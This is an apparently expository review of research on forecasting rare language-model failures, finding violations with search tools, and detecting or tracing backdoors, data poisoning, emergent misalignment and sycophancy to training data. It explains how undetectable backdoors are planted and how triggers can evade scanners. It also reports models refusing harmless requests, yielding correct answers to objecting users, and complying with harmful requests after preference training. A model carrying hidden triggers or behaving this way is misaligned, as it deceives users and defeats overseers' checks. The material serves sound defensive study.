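A model that refuses a dangerous request in a test may still have had a one in 10,000 chance of complying, and a pass-or-fail result doesn't record that chance. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use such chances to forecast failures that no test has produced. They define a query's elicitation probability $p$ as the probability that a reply sampled from the model shows the unwanted behaviour. They estimate $p$ by sampling many replies, or calculate the probability of one particular harmful reply directly.

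They then convert each probability to a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of unusually large observations, suggests that at the high end the logarithm of the fraction of queries scoring above $\psi$ should fall roughly along a straight line. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it. If $Q(n)$ is the elicitation probability that one query in $n$ exceeds, the line implies

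$$-\log Q(n) \approx C\,n^{-k},$$

where the fit determines the constants $C$ and $k$.

Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above $10^{-8}$, and one in 1,000 has one above $10^{-4}$. The exponent halves when the queries are ten times rarer. If that pattern continues, one query in 10,000 will exceed $10^{-2}$, and one in 100,000 will exceed $10^{-1}$. A developer with only 1,000 test queries, on which the model almost never misbehaved, could therefore expect some queries in a large deployment to elicit the misbehaviour one time in ten.

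Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 900 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, and 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across all their settings, the forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was too low 72 percent of the time.

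They also gave a model 100,000 different sets of instructions, such as to act as a medical or sales assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. From test sets in which no instructions had made the misaligned answer more likely than not, they forecast how often instructions in a larger set would do so. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 11 on average, compared with more than 10,000 for the simpler method.

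Many small probabilities can also add up. If 100,000 queries each have a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful reply, the chance of at least one harmful reply is about 63 percent.

The experiments covered deployments up to a thousand times larger than the tests, and the test and deployment queries came from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues warn that attackers may adapt to the model and that people may use it in new settings. The extrapolation also works only if the observed near misses are informative about the worst cases. A backdoor may produce no near misses, and then the ten highest scores among 1,000 queries without the trigger will be the same whether or not the backdoor exists.

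### Making rare events less rare

Several groups sample failures more often than they would naturally occur and then correct their estimates to account for this. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling. It draws replies from a second model that produces harmful text more readily, then weights each reply by how likely the original model was to write it, relative to the second model. A harmful reply that is 1,000 times more likely under the second model counts as one thousandth of a failure. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) samples only from the original model but keeps shifting effort towards unfinished replies that seem likely to end in failure.

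Importance sampling of this kind estimates the risk of a rare reply to a given input, but the risk from rare inputs is harder to estimate. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) considers failures with probabilities between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-9}$, and reports that for the rarest ones a search over inputs often finds no input that triggers the failure, so the estimate falls to zero.

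RareTrap, the method from Eshra and colleagues, estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. Suppose we want to know how often random prompts produce an extremely long reply. We could draw 1,000 prompts, keep the 100 with the longest replies, and randomly change those to produce 1,000 new prompts whose replies are at least as long. After five such rounds, each cutting the probability by a factor of ten, perhaps 300 of the 1,000 prompts pass the target length. The estimate is then $10^{-5} \times 0.3$, or three in a million. Eshra and colleagues applied the method to excessively long replies and to repetitive ones, in some cases with as few as 200 evaluations.

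The approach relies on failures coming in degrees, so that a fairly long reply is a step towards a very long one. A trigger that works completely or not at all might offer no such steps. The probabilities are also for artificial prompts, which RareTrap generates by converting random numbers into tokens. Estimates varied substantially when Eshra and colleagues changed the source of prompts, and they caution against reading the estimates as rates in deployment.

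### Searching for violations with SURF

A developer who mainly wants to find failures can give up on estimating their frequency. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, search for ordinary-looking prompts that make a model use a normal behaviour in the wrong place. Their tool, SURF, needs a written rubric describing the failure, such as "contradicts the user when the user is right". It also needs a list of prompt attributes, such as "is in Russian" or "restricts the format of the answer". Murray and colleagues took theirs from the prompts in an open fine-tuning dataset. SURF then repeats a loop:

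1. Draw up to five attributes and have a language model write a prompt with all of them. A typical round produces 360 prompts.
2. Run the target model on each prompt.
3. Have another language model score each reply from 0 to 100 against the rubric, where anything above 70 is a clear failure.
4. Keep the highest-scoring prompts from all rounds so far.
5. Give each attribute a weight equal to the total score of the kept prompts that contain it, and draw attributes for the next round in proportion to these weights.

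A typical search runs 15 copies of this loop for up to 20 rounds, using at most 108,000 prompts. Our random test used about as many, but the search's later prompts concentrate on combinations that have already caused trouble.

Murray and colleagues ran SURF on leading models of the time and on Tülu 3, an open model. The table gives the percentage of the 75 prompts from each search that produced a violation.

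| Model | Refusing a harmless request | Wrongly contradicting the user | Ignoring the user's distress or other needs | Unneeded code | Unneeded mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 | 52 | 12 | 28 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 39 | 91 | 15 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 | 9 | 39 | 32 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 100 | 23 | 63 | 0 | 4 |
| Gemini 3 | 13 | 12 | 88 | 12 | 8 |
| Grok 4.1 mini | 100 | 13 | 60 | 4 | 24 |
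| Tülu 3 | 97 | 85 | 100 | 47 | 13 |

SURF chose the prompts for causing failures, so these are not failure rates in ordinary use. Some of the prompts were very simple. When asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 13. Most failures were repeatable. The researchers reworded each of the top 45 prompts from nine of the searches in 20 ways and sampled 100 replies to every version. Average failure rates were generally in the tens of percent, and rewording lowered them only slightly.

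SURF can find new inputs that trigger a failure, but only if a rubric describes that failure. It will probably miss failures that depend on a phrase its attributes don't suggest. A search that finds nothing doesn't put an upper bound on the failure rate, as random testing would, because its prompts don't represent any fixed population of users.

### From a failure back to the data

Murray and colleagues then trace failures with a companion tool, TURF. A language model first lists ten attributes for every prompt and every response in the fine-tuning data. Given a failing prompt and reply, TURF identifies which attributes of the reply make it a violation and finds the 1,000 most similar response attributes in the training data. It then counts how often each kind of prompt accompanies those responses. The suspected cause is the attribute of the failing prompt with the highest count.

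TURF was used on Tülu 3 because that model's training data is public. The model sometimes wrote code when a prompt merely used formal vocabulary. TURF linked this to coding datasets full of elaborate language. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the fine-tuning data, and 85 percent of those uses come from one coding dataset. Tülu 3 also sometimes said that other companies' models came from its own developer, Ai2. TURF traced this to about 220 prompts about the model's identity, out of 940,000.

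TURF's counts show which features occur together in the data but, unlike influence scores, do not estimate the effect of changing the data. Murray and colleagues therefore checked one case by retraining. Tülu 3 produced answers denying that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, apparently because about 250 training examples in the same format rejected false claims about inventors. Removing such examples made the error less common, as did adding examples that confirmed true claims.

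An explanation of this kind can apply to inputs other than the one that prompted it. Murray and colleagues also used patterns in the training data to construct new test inputs. In one mathematics dataset, many prompts contained LaTeX, a typesetting code, and many responses used a Python algebra package that the finished model, Tülu 3, cannot run. When the researchers added LaTeX to questions from another dataset without changing their meaning, the model used the package 50 percent more often. Its accuracy fell because it often made up the package's output and got it wrong.

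They also rewrote 1,500 logic questions in the style of Tülu 3's data-extraction exercises, which call for very short answers. Tülu 3's answers became 70 percent shorter on average and its accuracy fell by 14 percent, while a comparison model, Qwen2-7B, changed little. The researchers could see why the rewritten questions might cause trouble without attribution scores for them, but they needed access to the training data and had to recognise which of its many patterns were worth testing.

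## Can attribution expose a trigger that nobody knows?

A backdoor trigger is harder to find than the habits that Murray and colleagues exposed, because whoever planted it chose something that ordinary requests don't contain. Random tests and searches guided by near misses can easily fail to find it. But if the backdoor came from poisoned training examples, those examples contain the trigger. An investigator who has the training data already has inputs that would set the backdoor off, and needs to work out which they are.

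### Backdoors that leave nothing in the data

A dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor without poisoning any data. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it reverse the model's decision on any application by changing the application slightly.

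Their first construction works on any classifier and uses digital signatures, which are codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce. Someone who can run the original and altered models but can't look inside them has no practical way to find even one input where their outputs differ. Any method that only tries inputs and examines outputs would therefore miss the backdoor.

The second construction withstands a full inspection of the model's parameters and training data. It applies to two simple kinds of network that learn from randomly generated features. The company trains on the agreed data with the agreed procedure and cheats only in how it draws the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can tell the resulting model from an honestly trained one, provided certain mathematical problems are as hard as computer scientists believe.

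Attribution can't expose this second kind of backdoor, because none of the training examples is poisoned. Even if the bank obtained an altered application and traced the decision back to the data, it would find only legitimate loan records. Publishing the training data therefore doesn't protect against a dishonest trainer.

Honest training rules out both constructions. A customer could enforce it by supplying the random numbers and demanding a proof that the trainer followed the procedure. Goldwasser and colleagues note that producing this proof takes considerably more work than the training itself, and that the approach is much harder when the customer also relies on the trainer's expertise.

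If the data are open and the training was honest, a planted backdoor must have come through the data. The theorems don't cover that case. Goldwasser and colleagues think such poisoning would probably be detectable, because earlier researchers found statistical traces of it inside trained networks, but they don't prove this. Their second construction also doesn't cover language models, in which training adjusts every layer.

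### When a trigger is just another feature

Poisoned examples in open data are hard to find for another reason. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that without assumptions about the data or the attack, nobody can distinguish a trigger from a natural feature. They pasted computer-generated hats onto photographs of cats in ImageNet. The altered images were still correctly labelled pictures of cats, but classifiers trained on the resulting dataset leaned towards "cat" whenever a hat appeared in a picture of something else.

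Sometimes an attacker doesn't have to change the training set. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier answer "tennis ball", and in another study, adding antlers to CIFAR-10 pictures made "deer" a more likely answer.

Every defence must therefore assume something, and an attacker who knows the assumption can try to violate it. Some defences assume that poisoned examples form a separate cluster in the network's internal features, and others assume that the trigger is small. The hat violates the second assumption because it is large, yet it doesn't look out of place.

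This argument rests on examples and definitions, unlike the theorems about undetectable backdoors. It shows only that the data alone can't reveal whether someone planted a feature on purpose. A developer who wants warning of surprising behaviour may not need to know that, since a classifier that mistakes anything with antlers for a deer is a problem whether or not anyone planted that feature. But a large dataset has a vast number of features, and the developer still has to decide which to examine first.

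### Training examples as queries

Khaddaj and colleagues propose to start with the strongest feature, meaning the one whose examples most affect the model's outputs on other examples that share it. A feature $\phi$ is anything that an input either has or lacks, such as a red square in the corner. Let $\Phi(S)$ be the training examples that have it, and $f(z; S')$ the output on example $z$ of a model trained on the subset $S'$. The average output on examples with the feature, when exactly $k$ such examples were in the training subset, is

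$$g_\phi(k) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \Phi(S)}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[f(z;S') \;\big|\; |\Phi(S')| = k,\; z \notin S'\big]\Big].$$

The feature's strength is the gain from one more example:

$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k).$$

Each $z$ is a training example that the model in question did not train on. The queries come from the training set, so nobody has to guess the trigger.

To observe strength in practice, the researchers put a small red square on a random 1 percent of CIFAR-10's training pictures and changed their labels to a single class. They trained 100,000 networks on random halves of the data and grouped them by how many poisoned pictures each had seen. The output in favour of the false label rose steadily with that number on pictures with the square, but didn't change on other pictures.

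Measuring strength this way requires knowing which pictures have the square. Datamodels remove that requirement. Write $w_{zi}$ for the coefficient of training example $i$ in the datamodel for query $z$. For a feature with $p$ examples out of $n$, Khaddaj and colleagues show that the strength is approximately

$$\frac{1}{p}\sum_{z \in \Phi(S)}\left(\frac{1}{p}\sum_{i \in \Phi(S)} w_{zi} \;-\; \frac{1}{n-p}\sum_{i \notin \Phi(S)} w_{zi}\right).$$

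The expression inside the brackets is the average effect on $z$ of examples in the group, minus the average effect of examples outside it. We can calculate this difference for any group of training examples, even if nobody can say what the examples have in common.

Suppose there are four training pictures. A and B both contain the trigger, so including either one raises the output on the other by 0.9. C and D show the same animal, and including either one raises the output on the other by 0.2. All other effects are zero, and we ignore each picture's effect on itself. The strength is 0.45 for the group {A, B}, 0.1 for {C, D} and −0.275 for the mixed group {A, C}. Someone who compared every pair would pick out A and B without knowing what a trigger looks like.

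The method assumes that the trigger is stronger than every other feature with the same number of examples, when the training subset contains a given fraction of them (half, if the subsets are random halves). If the datamodels are also accurate enough, the poisoned examples are provably the group with the highest strength. Finding that group exactly is impractical for a real dataset, so Khaddaj and colleagues search for it approximately:

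1. Choose a group size and start with a random group of training examples.
2. Swap one member for one non-member, choosing the swap that most increases the strength, and repeat until no swap helps.
3. Do this 1,000 times for each of several group sizes.
4. Score each training example by how often it ends up in the final groups, with less weight for larger groups.
5. Delete the highest-scoring 10 percent of the data and retrain.

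They tested this on eight attacks on CIFAR-10, with 1.5 to 10 percent of the data poisoned. Before the clean-up, accuracy on pictures with the trigger ranged from 11 to 76 percent across the attacks. Afterwards it ranged from 83 to 85 percent, while accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. An existing defence, which assumes that poisoned examples don't help the model on clean ones, did better on six of the attacks and reduced accuracy on ordinary pictures by less in all eight. But on one of the other two attacks, it restored accuracy to only 71 percent, compared with 85 percent for the new method.

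The method initially failed on an attack that poisoned 5 percent of the pictures. The researchers computed the trigger's strength at every training example, but a random poisoned example had a higher value than a random clean one only 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. A random half of the data still contained about 1,250 poisoned pictures, apparently enough to teach the backdoor fully, so adding one more made no difference and the measured strength was close to zero. With random subsets of 30 percent of the data instead of half, the 61 percent figure rose to 99 percent.

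Khaddaj and colleagues could diagnose this failure because they knew which pictures were poisoned. An investigator who didn't know would have to try several subset sizes without knowing which result to trust. The method also required retraining 100,000 networks for each attack, which is feasible for small image classifiers but not for large language models.

### Self-influence

Self-influence, the score that Koh and Liang used to find mislabelled emails, is a much cheaper way to use the training data as queries. It measures each example's influence on its own loss:

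$$\text{self-influence}(z_i) = \nabla L(z_i)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z_i).$$

This needs one score per example instead of one per pair. But it leaves out the effects of examples on each other, which revealed A and B.

The omission matters because a model fits each poisoned example well once there are enough of them, as the ridge model did with nine copies of the trigger example. Self-influence fades even faster than the representer weights did, because the gradient appears twice in the formula. Each of the nine copies would have less than a hundredth of the score that one copy would have on its own.

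*Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) shows that ordinary attribution has a milder form of the same problem. Hammoudeh and Lowd trained networks to distinguish frogs from aeroplanes, using 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures and 150 handwritten zeros labelled "aeroplane". Networks trained without the zeros were close to guessing on a new zero, while networks trained with them always classified it as an aeroplane, so the 150 zeros clearly determined the answer. Yet none of the four standard attribution methods tested consistently ranked zeros among the five most influential examples for a new zero. The networks had learned the zeros so well that the losses on them were usually several orders of magnitude smaller than the losses on the other pictures.

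Hammoudeh and Lowd's remedy is to divide every gradient by its length, so that only its direction counts. Applied to TracIn, which compares gradients at several saved copies of the model, this gives

$$\text{GAS}(z_i, q) = \sum_{t} \frac{\eta_t}{b}\,\cos\big(\nabla L(z_i;\theta_t),\, \nabla L(q;\theta_t)\big),$$

where $\eta_t$ is the size of the training step at saved copy $t$ and $b$ is the number of examples in a batch. With this correction, the zeros consistently filled the top five places.

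The correction doesn't work for self-influence, because any gradient has a cosine of 1 with itself, so every example would get the same score. Self-influence can still help find isolated errors, such as a single wrong label, but a successful backdoor usually depends on many consistent examples.

### Checking inputs as they arrive

Hammoudeh and Lowd also use attribution to recognise an attack when someone attempts it. They reason that an attacker who can add only a few training examples needs each one to have a large influence on the inputs under attack. Many training examples have a weak influence on most inputs, but an unusually large number have a strong influence on a target of the attack. The method does not require anyone to know the trigger or the correct answer, because it computes influence on the label the model predicted.

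For each input, the method calculates the GAS score of every training example. From each score, it subtracts the median, then divides by a measure of spread that outliers barely affect. It takes, say, the tenth-largest result as the input's anomaly score, so that one or two odd training examples can't make the score high. Inputs with the highest anomaly scores are the suspected targets. For a confirmed target, the investigator deletes the most influential training examples, retrains, and repeats until the prediction changes.

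The experiments covered two backdoor attacks, on speech and pictures, and two attacks without a trigger, on pictures and text. The method identified the targets almost perfectly in three of the four attacks. In the fourth, which aimed at a single picture, the target's average rank was still better than 1.25, where 1 is the most suspicious. The text attack used 50 poisoned examples among more than 67,000, and the clean-up removed 99.6 percent of the poisoned examples and 0.02 percent of the clean data.

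The clean-up continues until the attack fails on the analysed input, so its effect on other inputs is more informative. Cleaning up after one target cut the speech attack's overall success rate from 100 to 4.7 percent and the picture backdoor's from 90.5 to 11.9 percent.

Hammoudeh and Lowd then adapted the single-picture attack to evade their own method, but the target's average rank worsened only from 1.16 to 1.28. They acknowledge that the method may fail if poisoned examples are very few or make up a large share of the data (10 percent, for instance), or if an attacker finds a way to change the prediction without unusual influence.

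This kind of attribution can only start once the input arrives, but it can finish before any harm occurs if the system withholds its answer until then, though the wait could be long. The calculation compares the input with every training example at every saved copy of the model, so checking one input in the text attack experiment took more than 67,000 comparisons per copy. To reduce the work, the training gradients can be computed once for many inputs, and a quick first pass using only the final copy can select the most suspicious tenth of those inputs for a full check. However, the largest model in these experiments had only 125 million parameters.

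The normal range of anomaly scores varies with the model and data, so Hammoudeh and Lowd rank inputs against each other instead of applying a fixed threshold. A live system would need a stock of earlier inputs for comparison and a rule for when to raise an alarm. With millions of users, that rule would have to produce very few false alarms.

### Measuring the right output

Having the triggered input may not be enough either. Li and colleagues showed that rankings for clothing pictures depend on which output is measured, and they found a much larger effect in a backdoored language model. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on science questions with explained answers. Some examples paired a trigger in a particular context with a specified wrong answer, while others paired the same trigger in a different context with the correct answer. After training, the model gave the specified wrong answer to 81 percent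 of the questions that had both the trigger and the right context, and it remained about 94 percent accurate when either was missing.

An attribution method should pick out the first group of examples but not the second. Li and colleagues tried four methods with four outputs. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 when all the poisoned examples rank above all the others. A random order scored 0.105.

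| Method | Loss on the whole response | Loss on the explanation | Raw score of the answer | Answer's lead over the next best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 0.481 | 0.104 | 0.872 | 0.782 |
| Gradient similarity | 0.092 | 0.090 | 0.221 | 0.180 |
| TRAK | 0.089 | 0.087 | 0.193 | 0.184 |
| LESS | 0.091 | 0.088 | 0.183 | 0.207 |

TracIn was very accurate when it measured the answer's score but no better than chance when it measured the loss on the explanation. The loss on the whole response is a common default, but it averages over every token, and the planted answer is only a small part of the text. Deleting the 10% of examples that TracIn ranked highest by the answer's score cut the attack's success rate from 81% to about 5%, with little change in ordinary accuracy.

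No single output is the best one to measure for every fault. When Li and colleagues corrupted the explanations in the training data instead of the answers, gradient similarity scored 0.596 with the loss on the explanation and only 0.242 with the answer's lead. They had planted each fault, so they knew what to measure. An investigator who finds a strange reply has to guess which part of it the model learned from the poisoned data.

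The experiment also ranked training examples by the length of their gradients, which requires no query. This score is close to self-influence without the Hessian, and at 0.115 it was barely better than a random order.

### Recovering the trigger from the model

Someone who downloads a model often has no access to its training data, but may be able to recover some of it. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that backdoored language models tend to memorise their poisoned examples and will often reproduce them. Their scanner uses this to reconstruct the trigger from the model alone:

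1. Give the model only the formatting markers that normally come before a user's message, and let it continue under 510 different sampling settings. The outputs often include whole poisoned examples.
2. Find strings that recur across the outputs.
3. Put fragments of these strings in front of a few ordinary questions and look for three signs of a trigger: the model draws little on the fragment when it processes the rest of the prompt, its output becomes more predictable, and its reply departs from the one it would normally give.
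4. Test whether any of the ten best fragments substantially changes the model's behaviour.

The scanner doesn't score training examples, so it isn't an attribution method, but it too relies on the trigger being in the training text. It detected 36 of 41 models that had learned to repeat a fixed hostile sentence, and five of six that had learned to write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so small a sample, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 21 percent. When it missed a fixed-sentence backdoor, either step 2 had failed to isolate the trigger or step 3 had left it out of the top ten.

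The final test requires some knowledge of what the backdoor does, although the search doesn't. Bullwinkel and colleagues used one test for replies that become nearly identical and another for vulnerabilities in code. Someone would have to devise a separate test for a subtler change in behaviour.

Many backdoors respond to inputs that only resemble the trigger, which gives a search the near misses it needs. In the smallest models, with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly matters and that quite different words can also elicit the harmful response. But Bullwinkel and colleagues found that susceptibility varied between models, and they warn that an attacker could train a backdoor to respond only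 to the exact trigger. They also tested mainly fixed phrases, so their scanner may miss triggers that depend on context.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tested the idea on a trigger defined by meaning. They trained a model to quote the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter, then drew 512 samples from it without a prompt. Only one sample was related to the backdoor, and it was a question about the title of the fourth Harry Potter book, which would not have activated it. About 5 percent of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, so about 26 samples would have contained it if they had reproduced the fine-tuning data in proportion. The test used a single sampling setting rather than the full scanner, so it shows that leakage can be weak, but not that the scanner would have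 failed.

Haselhorst and colleagues offer a different detector that requires neither the trigger nor memorised text. They fine-tune a clean model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the imitation should be good on ordinary requests but poor near the trigger. They then run both models on a wide range of other prompts to find where they differ most. For the Harry Potter backdoor, the difference on general questions about the books was about six standard deviations above the average, even though such questions don't activate the backdoor. The question about the fourth book had the second-largest difference among the 512 samples.

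The detector can therefore point an investigator to the right topic if the test prompts come close enough to it. The researchers deliberately included a few groups of prompts near the triggers, which they expected any large collection of requests to contain. A trigger that is an arbitrary string has no neighbouring topics, so they don't expect the method to find it from ordinary prompts alone.

Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to find a backdoor's trigger when they already knew what the backdoor makes the model do. They used triggers that have a meaning, such as the year being 2028. They searched for changes to the model's internal activity that would make it perform the known action, then compared these changes with features they could interpret. This recovered the trigger in models with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

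## Can a named behaviour take the place of an unknown input?

Qin and colleagues knew what their backdoors made the models do, but not which inputs would trigger the backdoors. Similarly, developers can often list unwanted behaviours, such as flattering users or helping with crimes, long before they can list the inputs that would cause them. A behaviour-level query searches for training data that push the model towards one of these behaviours, whatever the input.

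### Traits as directions

When a language model reads a text, each of its layers represents every token as a list of numbers, called activations. A trait often corresponds roughly to a direction in the space of these lists. *Persona Vectors* (2025), by Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues, gives a recipe for finding such directions. As *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes it, the researchers prompted a model to exhibit a trait, prompted it to suppress the trait, and compared the activations. The difference between the two averages is the persona vector:

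$$v = \bar a_{\text{exhibit}} - \bar a_{\text{suppress}}.$$

Adding $v$ to the activations while the model writes makes the trait stronger, and subtracting it makes the trait weaker. This is called steering, and it shows that the direction affects the model's behaviour rather than merely correlating with it. Finding $v$ doesn't require an input on which the model misbehaves unprompted, but someone has to name the trait and write instructions that bring it out.

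Much of the research on these directions concerns emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrowly flawed data, such as insecure code, makes a model misbehave on unrelated questions. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) requires that both the prompts and the content of the misbehaviour fall outside the subject of the fine-tuning data, and that the misbehaviour not simply reflect a loss of ability. Researchers have also produced the effect with bad advice, with reinforcement learning and even with some harmless data.

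Ordinary attribution handles such cases badly, because the harmful reply and the training examples behind it may have no words in common.

### The formula for Concept Influence

In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues keep the structure of an influence function but change what it measures. Let $a(x)$ be the activations at a chosen layer on the input $x$. The amount of the trait present is $f_v(x) = v \cdot a(x)$, and the score of a training example $z$ is

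$$\mathcal{I}_v(z) = -\nabla_\theta f_v(x)^\top H^{-1} \nabla_\theta L(z).$$

(Kowal and colleagues leave out the minus sign, which matches the convention used earlier for influence functions.) The formula uses the gradient of the trait in place of the gradient of an output. By the chain rule, $\nabla_\theta f_v(x) = J_x^\top v$, where $J_x$ describes how each parameter affects the activations on $x$. The direction $v$ is the same for every input, but $J_x$ changes with $x$, so the formula still needs a test input.

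In the experiments, the researchers took these inputs from a model they had already fine-tuned. They asked it evaluation questions, had a second model rate the replies for the trait, and averaged the gradients over the worst few. They therefore had examples of the misbehaviour before they computed any attribution scores.

Two approximations remove the test input. Replacing the inverse Hessian with the identity matrix gives

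$$\mathcal{I}_v(z) \approx -v^\top J_x J_z^\top \nabla_a L(z).$$

The product $J_x J_z^\top$ is the activation version of the tangent kernel. If we replace it with the identity matrix too, only $-v \cdot \nabla_a L(z)$ remains, which does not depend on $x$. This replacement assumes that a training example changes the activations on every input in the same way. A developer can use the resulting score to tell that an example promotes a trait, but not on which inputs the trait will appear.

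Kowal and colleagues connect this shortened formula to two simple scores. The projection difference, from *Persona Vectors*, compares the training response $y$ with the response $y'$ that the model would have given to the same prompt:

$$v \cdot \big[a(x_z, y) - a(x_z, y')\big].$$

The vector filter is just $v \cdot a(x_z, y)$. Suppose a flattering training response scores 3.0 on the sycophancy direction and the model's own response would score 2.9. The vector filter gives the example a high score, 3.0, but the projection difference is only 0.1 because the model's own response is already about as flattering.

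### Filtering by concept

Kowal and colleagues tested the scores on four fine-tuning datasets, each half harmless and half flawed. The flawed halves contained extreme opinions, insecure code, bad medical advice and wrong answers to school mathematics problems. The researchers ranked the examples by how much each should promote an "evil" trait, removed some of them and retrained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model.

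Removing the highest-scoring examples substantially reduced the trait in every case. Training on only the top 10 to 20 percent could produce a more "evil" model than training on everything. On the insecure-code data, *Concept Influence* reports scores of roughly 1 percent after training on the full dataset and 10 percent after training on the selected part. A small share of the examples can therefore cause most of the harm, and including the harmless examples in training can make that harm harder to see.

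For "evil", the full formula gave the best results on all four datasets. The vector filter sometimes failed completely on the mathematics data, which had little in common with the test questions. For sycophancy, though, the projection difference was best on the opinions and medical datasets. Scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds with the vector filter, 142 with the projection difference and 1,170 with the full formula, not counting the time to prepare the inverse Hessian.

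The vector filter also did well on OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all the English conversations raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but also raised its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Fine-tuning on only the 5 percent that the filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score and an "evil" score of 0.8.

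Kowal and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to see what the influential examples had in common. This is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large set, and people can often recognise what a feature represents. One query was a fine-tuned model's reply to a question about revenge. The reply recommended buying a weapon and mentioned identity checks and free-speech law in passing. The examples picked out by ordinary influence functions shared features for legal terms and tax relief, while those picked out by Concept Influence shared features for conspiracy theories, criminality and historical oppression.

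In a small experiment on backdoors, the direction came from comparing models instead of from a named trait. A story-writing model with 33 million parameters had learned to produce hostile text after a special tag. The researchers looked for features that had appeared only with the backdoor training and used them as $v$. The best set of features found the poisoned examples with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.946. The researchers did not specify the trigger or the behaviour, but they did have a copy of the model from before the backdoor training and a separate set of clean data.

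### Tracing a failure in OLMo 2

The filtering experiments used flaws that researchers had planted. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) studied a failure that arose by accident in OLMo 2 7B, an open model from Ai2. The failure appeared during training on preference data, which are pairs of responses to the same prompt with one marked as better. The training method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), makes the better response more likely relative to the other.

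Before DPO, the model refused certain harmful requests. Afterwards, it often complied if the request came with a formatting instruction, such as "no more than 50 words". Without the instruction, it still refused. Xiao and Aranguri traced the change as follows:

1. Collect 150 harmful requests with formatting instructions that the model refuses before DPO and complies with afterwards.
2. Run both replies to each request through the pre-DPO model and subtract the refusal's average activations from those of the harmful reply. The mean of the 150 differences is the probe.
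3. For each of the 378,000 preference pairs, subtract the rejected response's activations from the accepted response's.
4. Rank the pairs by the cosine similarity between this difference and the probe.

The top pairs were mostly harmful or explicit requests in which the accepted response complied and the rejected one refused. Removing the top 30,000 pairs and repeating DPO reduced the harmful behaviour by 63 percent, without worsening results on tests of mathematics, instruction following or excessive refusal. Swapping the accepted and rejected labels on those pairs reduced it by 78 percent but slightly worsened results in mathematics. Twenty language models had written the responses, and leaving out the four most problematic models reduced the behaviour by 84 percent.

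The probe did better than a gradient-based method and a language model that judged toxicity for the largest removals, but worse than both for the smallest. Ranking the dataset cost about $30 with the probe, $320 with gradients and $500 with the judge, excluding the cost of building the probe. To find the 150 requests, the researchers started with 8,000 and sampled 100 replies to each in each of four conditions (with and without the formatting instruction, before and after DPO), for a total of 3.2 million replies.

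A language model wrote the 150 requests, but the 120 test prompts came from real conversations. Scores built from one set of inputs therefore identified data that mattered for other inputs, including ones with different kinds of formatting instruction. This counts against the narrower version of premise 3, on which attribution helps with an input only through the scores for that input. But the scores predicted what a change in the data would do, and the researchers had already found the failure. (Xiao and Aranguri also tried clustering prompts and training pairs without naming a behaviour.)

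### A trait spread across the whole dataset

The same approach failed on the next generation of the model. Blank, Ying and colleagues measured how often OLMo 3 7B gives up a correct answer when the user objects (*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, 2026). DPO raised the rate from 12 to 32 percent. Removing up to 60,000 of the 260,000 preference pairs, chosen with a probe, had little effect.

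The data contain no obvious examples of the behaviour. Only 4 percent of the pairs have more than one turn, and the user corrects a fact in only 11 pairs, usually one the model had in fact got wrong. The cause seems to be the choice of models that wrote the responses. In about half the dataset, Qwen3-32B wrote every accepted response and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one. The larger model gives in to objections 22.5 times as often. Training on that half alone produced the behaviour at a rate of 35 percent, and reversing the labels lowered the rate to 0.6 percent. Each pair probably contributes too little to stand out in a ranking.

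Blank and colleagues could still predict the result from a property of the whole dataset. They trained 15 models on responses from different pairs of writers and compared each model's sycophancy with

$$\ln(s_C / s_R),$$

where $s_C$ is how often the writer of the accepted responses gives in to objections, and $s_R$ is the same figure for the writer of the rejected ones. This one number accounted for 76 percent of the variation. A developer who tests the two writers can therefore make a rough forecast before training, without scoring a single example.

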